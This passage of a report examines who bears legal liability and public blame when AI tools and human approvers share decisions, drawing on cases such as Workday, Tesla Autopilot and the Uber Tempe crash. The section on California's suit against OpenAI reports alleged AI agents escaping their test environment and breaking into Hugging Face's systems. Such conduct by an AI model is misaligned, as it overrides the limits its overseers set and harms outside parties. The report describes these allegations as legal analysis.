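She also wanted to close a gap. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who use it don't know. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

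An agent normally works subject to the principal's control, yet Lin thought it mattered that nobody had alleged that employers kept Workday's tools under "tight control". If employers had done so, suing Workday would add little to suing them. Chang resolves this apparent conflict by separating the right to control from its use. An employer can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. Those powers are enough to make it the principal, even if it cannot see how the software scores anyone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the employers have formal authority over hiring, but Workday may have much of the real authority.

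Some of Workday's products only make recommendations, which a recruiter then reviews. Chang would still treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override them. This would stop vendors from avoiding liability by pointing to a review that is only a formality, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on how its customers review recommendations, which it may not know. The developer of the hospital's tool could be an agent at a hospital that allows one minute per file but not at one that allows ten. The developer could find out by measuring how quickly its customers approve recommendations and how often they depart from them, and Chang's rule would give it a reason to do so.

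No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and on the rest she decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let other applicants over forty join the age claim. According to Chang, Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

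In June 2026, Lin mostly rejected another attempt to narrow the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday called the claims false and said its tools do not make hiring decisions. The court then refused to let Workday appeal before the case is over, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). The two sides are still collecting evidence, and the law firm Seyfarth Shaw expects this stage to give Workday a chance to show that its customers control how they use the tools (*EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026).

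The patient with the broken hip could not use these laws, which cover employment, but Lin's distinction fits the hospital's tool. A tool that only listed patients whose blood pressure was above a threshold the hospital chose would resemble the spreadsheet, while a trained risk score takes part in the decision.

### Custody of things in French law

Under French law, whoever has custody of a thing must pay for the damage it causes, and the victim does not have to prove fault. France's highest court for private disputes, the Cour de cassation, defined custody in the *Franck* case of 1941. In 1929, a thief in Nancy had taken a doctor's car and run over and killed a postman, whose family sued the doctor. The court held that the doctor was not the custodian, because the theft had deprived him of the "use, direction and control" of the car.

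This test depends on power over the thing, not ownership. Employees are generally not liable under it, because French courts do not treat someone who uses a thing on an employer's instructions as its custodian. An employed doctor would not have custody of the hospital's tool, even if the doctor signed its recommendations.

The *Franck* test gives an odd result when a thing is dangerous because of how it was made. In 1956 the Cour de cassation considered a case in which oxygen cylinders had exploded during a delivery, and ruled that the carrier was not automatically their custodian just because it had physical possession of them. Even a carrier that drives carefully cannot check the inside of a sealed cylinder.

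Lawyers and courts then began to distinguish custody of a thing's behaviour, which belongs to whoever is using it, from custody of its structure, which can stay with the maker. Courts later held more generally that an owner who hands a thing over remains responsible unless the recipient also gets the means to prevent the damage.

A French court would probably apply the country's special rules on medical accidents to the hospital, and lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a "thing". Still, the distinction between structure and behaviour fits the example quite well. The developer has custody of the tool's structure, including its failure to read nurses' notes, while the hospital has custody of its behaviour, including the threshold and the pace of approval. The distinction would be much less clear for a tool that kept learning from the hospital's records, because its structure would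 depend on how the hospital used it.

### The manufacturer's control in EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with products that change after sale. It replaces a 1985 law under which the maker of a defective product pays for injuries even if nobody proves the maker was at fault. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

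Under the 1985 law, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. That makes sense for a ladder, but a developer may change its software every week. The new Directive therefore defines "manufacturer's control". The maker has it if:

- it supplies or integrates a component, an update or a modification, or allows someone else to do so; or
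- it is able to supply software updates, itself or through another company.

While the maker has this control, it is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. An ability to control counts as control even if the maker never uses it, as with an employer's right to control.

Suppose the developer learns in March that the tool misses falls and could send out a correction, but doesn't. If the patient breaks a hip in June, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the tool was safe by the standards that applied when the hospital bought it. The doctor's hasty signature would not reduce what the developer owes the patient either, because under the Directive a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. If the hospital had retrained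 the tool without the developer's permission, the hospital could itself count as the manufacturer.

The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases may not be defective. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The Directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone like Mobley.

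In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed comparing the parties' control to decide who is liable. It distinguished the front-end operator, who mainly decides to use a technology and benefits from it, from the back-end operator, who continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. For technologies that could do serious harm in public, such as driverless vehicles and drones, the operator with more control over the risk would be liable even if it was not at fault.

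In the hospital example, the front-end operator is the hospital and the back-end operator is the developer. A judge would have to decide whether the failure to read nurses' notes gave the developer more control over the fall than the one-minute limit gave the hospital. A patient who sued only the operator with less control could lose. The European Parliament avoided this problem in a 2020 proposal that would have made all operators liable to the victim and left them to divide the cost by their degrees of control. The Directive also avoids it, because it does not require a maker to have more control than anyone else.

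In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for negligence claims, which would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would probably have helped the patient little, because its preamble excluded harm that follows from a person's own assessment when the AI only gave advice. The stated ground was that people can trace such harm to a human act. The doctor's one-minute signature might therefore have been enough to take the case outside the directive. Tests for token human involvement are meant to prevent the same problem.

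### Warnings that pass through the doctor

In American law, a drug company usually has to warn the doctor, but not the patient, about a drug's risks. The doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary", knows the patient and can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Once the company has given the doctor an adequate warning, the doctor is responsible for deciding what the patient needs to hear.

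Warning the doctor instead of the patient makes sense only if the doctor judges the risk for that patient. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic had given a baby a polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. A federal appeals court held that the maker should have ensured that a warning reached the family, because nobody at the clinic had weighed the risk for this child and the maker had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine in this way. The Restatement (Third) of Torts now generalizes this exception, requiring a maker to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that their doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

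Whether courts will extend the rule to AI software is uncertain. If they do, the developer could meet its duty at a careful hospital by telling the doctors that the tool does not account for falls. If the developer knows that a hospital gives its doctors one minute to review each file, it might also have to tell the patients. A sentence on the discharge form could work well, because patients usually know if they have fallen recently.

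The rule can also leave a developer better off when its customers are careless. In many American courts, the patient has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. If the doctor never reads anything from the developer, the claim can fail for that reason.

### Exclusive control and unexplained accidents

When an injured person cannot find out what went wrong, courts can infer negligence from the accident itself under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. Barrels rarely fall out of buildings when people handle them carefully, and the flour dealer's staff were in charge of this one, so the dealer had to explain the accident or pay damages. Courts traditionally required the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the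 injury, because otherwise the accident might have been someone else's fault.

In a hospital, one person rarely has exclusive control. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him use the inference of negligence against everyone who had been in charge of him or of the equipment, and left each of them to explain their conduct. It reasoned that he would otherwise depend on the staff's willingness to tell him what had happened.

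Patients who cannot see what happened in an approval chain are in a similar position. But the inference also requires an accident of a kind that seldom happens without negligence. The tool is wrong in 5% of cases, so some patients will go home too early even if the developer, the hospital and the doctor are all careful. One patient's broken hip is therefore weak evidence of negligence. If the tool marked every patient on a ward for discharge one night after a faulty data transfer, the case would be much more like that of the falling barrel.

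### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Liability can depend on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when a program acted while nobody was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. The program's designer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for when it had too little market data. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its price data, and the program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. No person at either firm approved the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

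Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake and that B2C2 must have known. Under Singapore's law on mistake, that could have made the contracts void. The court held, by four to one, that B2C2's program had no knowledge of its own because it always gave the same response to the same inputs. The court instead considered what the programmer knew and believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen a mistake at once.

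The decision, which is final, places the relevant knowledge with the person who set the program's rules in advance, much as rules for trading algorithms place control with whoever sets their limits. That works for a program whose designer typed in the number 10, but nobody typed in the hospital tool's rule that sends home patients who have fallen, and the people who trained the tool may not know that it follows such a rule. Mance's approach would work better for such a tool because it does not depend on what the designer had in mind.

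An approval gate also changes the answer because someone is present when the decision takes effect. If the nurse tells the doctor about the fall before the doctor signs, the doctor's knowledge matters, regardless of what the programmer was thinking.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury can divide fault between the person operating a machine and the company that designed it. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He was using Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

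McGee was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla argued he was entirely at fault because he was distracted. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

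In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). CBT News, which covers car dealers, reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a third of the total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so the total of about $243 million that Tesla owes does not reflect its share of the fault.

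A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July arguing that carmakers should not have to add nonstandard safety features. Fortune (2025) reports that other carmakers worry about being liable when drivers act recklessly.

The jury's percentages measure fault, not control. McGee had almost complete control over the car in the last seconds before the crash, since he could have looked up and braked. Tesla had no control at that moment, but years earlier it had decided where Autopilot would work and how closely the system would monitor drivers, and those decisions affected every Tesla owner.

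A jury in the hospital case might similarly assign 10% of the fault to the doctor, 50% to the hospital and 40% to the developer. No formula determines these shares, and another jury might choose very different ones. But dividing fault gives each party some reason to be careful, and the jury doesn't have to pretend that only one of them was in control.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued the AI developer OpenAI over a break-in that July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says that it found out only days later, after the break-in was over, when Hugging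 Face told it.

On these facts, OpenAI could not control the attack in real time because it had not noticed it. The state's case rests on OpenAI's earlier choices. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and treats this loss of control as evidence against the company rather than an excuse.

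Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits from risky practices. The doctrine fits the state's argument because California courts have held that liability depends on whether the defendant helped create the nuisance, even if it does not control the property involved. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

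The patient with the broken hip could similarly argue that the hospital created conditions that made careless signatures likely, even though it did not control what the doctor did at the moment of signing.

### Making the cheapest avoider pay

Some lawyers and economists think courts should focus less on which party controlled a decision. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

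Suppose 40 of the tool's 800 monthly discharge recommendations at one hospital are wrong, and each wrong discharge does $10,000 of harm on average. For $200,000, the developer could make the tool read nurses' notes, which would prevent half of the wrong discharges at all 100 hospitals that use it, or 2,000 in the first month at $100 each. The hospital could give its doctors ten minutes a file instead of one, which would take 150 extra hours a month and cost $22,500 at $150 an hour. If careful reading catches 80% of the errors, it would prevent 32 wrong discharges a month at about $700 each.

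The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, although it has never made a decision about an individual patient. The doctor can do little to prevent the harm without working 150 unpaid hours a month. Making the doctor liable would mostly lead the doctor to refuse safe discharges.

But the hospital should act too. After the developer's correction, careful reading would still catch 16 of the remaining 20 wrong discharges at about $1,400 each, far less than the $10,000 of harm each would do. If the developer had to pay for every injury, the hospital would have no financial reason to slow its doctors down. Placing all liability on the single cheapest avoider works badly when several parties can each take a worthwhile precaution. Dividing the liability, or making each party liable for its own negligence, gives them all a reason to act.

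The patient could easily have told the doctor about the fall, so a crude version of the test would, oddly, leave the patient to bear the loss. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff improved the test in 1972 by looking for the party in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the result. The patient doesn't know that the tool fails to read nurses' notes, so this version points back to the developer and the hospital. It depends partly on what each party knows, and knowledge is also part of most accounts of control.

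Philosophers who see private law as a matter of justice between two people have a deeper objection. Ernest Weinrib holds that a court should make a defendant pay because the defendant wronged this victim, not because payment would give firms useful incentives. Suppose the developer clearly warned the hospital that the tool ignores falls, and its contract required staff to spend ten minutes on each file, but the hospital broke the contract to save money. The developer could still prevent the most injuries for the least money, but it seems unfair to make it pay for the hospital's decision.

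Defenders of Calabresi's approach can reply that the law already makes people pay without fault. An employer pays for harm caused by an employee's mistake, and a custodian pays for harm caused by a thing in their custody, even if neither behaved badly. This reply is good when applied to firms, which profit from the risk and can pass the cost on through their prices, but much weaker when applied to an individual doctor, who can do neither.

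The dispute is also narrower than it looks, because a party must have some control over a risk to be its cheapest avoider. The developer that pays for the missing nurses' notes controlled what the tool reads, though not the discharge. A court can use fairness to rule out defendants who did nothing to create the risk or took every reasonable precaution, and then consider cost when choosing among the rest.

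Contracts may shift losses away from whichever party the courts hold liable. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates indemnities (promises by one party to cover another's losses) with its more than 10,000 customers, and regards this as a normal way to share risk. It probably is between firms with similar bargaining power, but a small hospital that depends on one developer might have to promise to cover all of the developer's losses. The developer would then have little reason to spend $200,000 on reading nurses' notes. The new EU Directive prevents a maker from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, but mostly leaves firms free to move the cost between themselves.

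## Whom people blame when a shared decision goes wrong

The jury in the Tesla case put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and a third on the company. Most failures never reach a jury, and people decide whom to blame from a news report or an internal inquiry. Approvers can lose a job or a reputation over those judgments without facing a lawsuit, and they may make different decisions about what to approve if they expect to be blamed.

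### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can serve a similar purpose, except that this person protects the system's reputation by taking the blame. The argument needs evidence that the person had little control over what happened, and separate evidence that people blamed them anyway.

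One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control, and the computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. To recover, the pilots needed to push the nose down.

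The plane's design made this hard to work out. Its wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

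Elish has good evidence that people blamed the pilots for the crash of Air France Flight 447. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news outlets led with the pilots' failure to react. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

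It is less clear that the pilots had little control. Elish accepts that they had enough knowledge and time to recover when the stall began, but argues that years of monitoring automated planes had left the junior pilots poorly prepared. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Elish's other main case, had a better excuse. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor during its partial meltdown in 1979, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and they relied on a misleading reading instead.

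Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, which the New York Times attributed to a computer mistake. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An approver is probably most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has studied the design.

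### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on Vasquez to act. She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

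Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Uber had removed several safeguards that might have made up for her inattention. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). It had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked afterwards what its operators had been doing, although it could.

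The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. The trade publication ISHN quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez differently. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) quotes her conclusion that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and notes that she gave no further explanation. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles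 Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

The Tempe crash supports Elish's argument that the human operator takes the blame, but it is weaker evidence that the operator has little control. Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, although investigators publicly criticised Uber too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, though Uber had made it more likely that an operator would fail to do so.

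### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

We can't tell from one case whether people blamed Vasquez for what she did or because she was the human in the car. In five experiments led by Awad and Levine (2020), participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a backup meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each one was to blame on a 100-point scale. When one was a machine, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that designed it.

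When only the backup made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the backup, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the person more. The gap in blame was about 17 points in the first two experiments, 11 in a later one that used realistic news articles, and less than 3 in the last, which showed similar articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That sample is the best guide to public opinion, so any general bias against the human driver may be small.

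Another comparison gives Elish more support. When a machine was the main driver, participants gave it a score of 68 if the backup was another machine, but 57 for the same mistake if the backup was a person. Adding a person took some of the blame off the machine, which could tempt a firm to add an approver for that reason alone.

In these stories, the person could have prevented the death by steering away, so the experiments don't test how people assign blame when the person could do very little. *Don't blame me* comes closer to testing this, although it measured how responsible participants felt, not how much others blamed them. Its 274 participants watched a delivery drone get into ten difficult situations and had seven seconds to choose a response to each. Some could choose from six actions, while an AI system limited others to four, two or one. In the final situation, the drone crashed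 whatever they chose.

Participants with only one action to accept or reject felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. This is reasonable if both options are viable, but a firm could exploit it by offering its approvers one sensible option and one useless one. Like the students in Douer and Meyer's experiments, people may judge their own influence fairly well in a simple task and still misjudge it when someone else has designed the choice.

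### Mock juries and medical advice

A doctor who uses AI can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge each mistake. It analysed answers from 1,356 American adults, after excluding about 700 others, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

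Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
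|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher for following the AI's advice, whichever dose it recommended, and 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. They seemed to care more about whether the doctor followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. They were also more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than of doctors who rejected good advice.

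The effect was much smaller by 2023, when the AI's agreement raised ratings from American adults by only 0.42 points. In all three newer groups, participants clearly preferred doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose over doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended the high dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. A doctor who expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow conventional advice, but no clear reason to follow or reject unusual advice. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, which might change their views.

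Mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something if an AI had caught it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which Michael Bernstein and his colleagues ran with more than 1,300 participants. In one story, a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient, although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

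Some of this difference is fair, because an AI's warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, as a colleague's would. But jurors see only a case in which the warning was right. If most of the AI's warnings are false alarms, even a good radiologist will occasionally dismiss a correct one. Telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third in the case where the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding.

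The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein points out that reading scans twice takes longer. A hospital often decides whether its radiologists have time for this, so it can affect how much blame they get for the same mistake.

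### Does blame reach the firm?

The mock jurors in that study judged only the radiologist, so they could not blame the hospital. Awad and Levine let some participants rate the company that designed the car, and report that it got about as much blame as the car. In *Don't blame me*, participants with only one option felt less responsible themselves, but they held the drone system's developer about as responsible as participants with more options did. The researchers did not ask about the organisation that employs the overseer.

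No participant in these experiments learned about an approver's workload and then had the chance to blame the employer. The experiments show that learning about the AI's errors or the reading procedure can make people blame a radiologist less, but not that they then blame the hospital more.

Researchers could test directly whether time pressure changes whom people blame, using the case of the patient who fell, went home too early and broke a hip. They would tell some participants that the doctor had ten minutes to review the file and others that a manager had allowed only one, then ask everyone how much they blamed the doctor, the hospital and the developer. If participants blamed the doctor less and the hospital more under the one-minute limit, publicity about working conditions could help correct unfair blame. If the limit made little difference, people who approve AI recommendations would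 need stronger legal protection.

The history of car safety suggests that the law can shift responsibility from drivers to manufacturers even when public opinion does not. Awad and Levine note that American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants before the 1960s, because people attributed crashes to drivers' mistakes. New laws then required manufacturers to design cars that protect people in a crash. Awad and Levine worry that if juries set the standards for automated cars, manufacturers will again face too little pressure.

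### Defensive deference

An approver who expects more blame for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice has a reason to defer to the AI even when they think it is wrong, a behavior we call defensive deference.

Suppose a doctor expects three times as much blame for wrongly refusing a recommendation as for wrongly accepting one, and thinks a recommendation has a 70% chance of being wrong. If wrongly accepting it brings one unit of blame, the expected blame is 0.7 units for accepting and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units for refusing. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame will accept. If the 70% estimate is accurate, accepting 100 such recommendations produces 70 errors, while refusing them would produce 30.

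This doctor refuses only when at least 75% sure that the tool is wrong. If wrongly refusing brought 1.2 times as much blame, the doctor would refuse when about 55% sure. The smaller effect in the newer American experiment would therefore matter a good deal if it carried over to real trials.

A doctor who defers defensively loses control they would otherwise have. They could recognise and stop the error but put another aim ahead of the patient's safety, like a doctor who signs an unsafe discharge because the ward needs the bed.

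Some evidence suggests that doctors feel this pressure. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study in psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position when they disagreed with an AI system. One also expected a psychiatrist who trusted the machine to be at fault if the patient died. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors may feel more pressure to defer if using AI becomes part of standard care. This evidence doesn't show how often such concerns change doctors' decisions. Awad and Levine suggest that drivers might similarly learn not to correct a car's mistakes if doing nothing leaves the blame with the machine.

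If hospital managers think the public will blame the doctor for a bad discharge, they have less reason to pay for doctors to spend more time on each file. The doctor is then less likely to catch the next error.

One partial remedy is for doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* supports advice to do this and to give a better reason than that the system recommended it. The paper also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. A written reason could show a jury that a refusal was careful even if it turned out to be wrong. But a hospital that demands reasons only for refusals gives its doctors another incentive to approve, so it should also ask for reasons for some approvals.

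### When the approver deserves blame

Some approvers deserve blame. If someone accepts a job catching a system's mistakes and then doesn't look for them, saying that the system made the mistake is a poor excuse. Approvers who were never blamed would also have less reason to check carefully.

Blame is easiest to justify when the approver:

- knew what the check required, and could have turned down the role or reported that the check was impossible;
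- had enough time and information to find this particular error;
- could have refused without being punished for it;
- skipped the check although colleagues in the same conditions usually did it.

Comparing colleagues helps to distinguish one person's carelessness from bad working conditions. If one doctor signs files without reading them while others with the same caseload read theirs, that doctor probably deserves blame. If nearly all of them sign without reading, the caseload is a better explanation. An employer can often check this in its records of how long each review took.

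By these standards, Vasquez deserves some blame. The NTSB found that neither fatigue nor inexperience with the system played a part in the crash, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But it also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from monitoring a system that usually works. Uber rarely checked on its operators, so it could not easily have known whether Vasquez was unusually careless or many others were doing the same. Either way, Uber was responsible for leaving her to do the job alone.

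The doctor had only one minute to read the file of the patient who fell, and so deserves little blame for missing the nurse's note, unless the doctor could safely have reported the workload and chose not to. But a doctor who had ten minutes, heard about the fall from the nurse and signed without examining the patient would deserve serious blame, even though the developer had built a tool that ignored nurses' notes.
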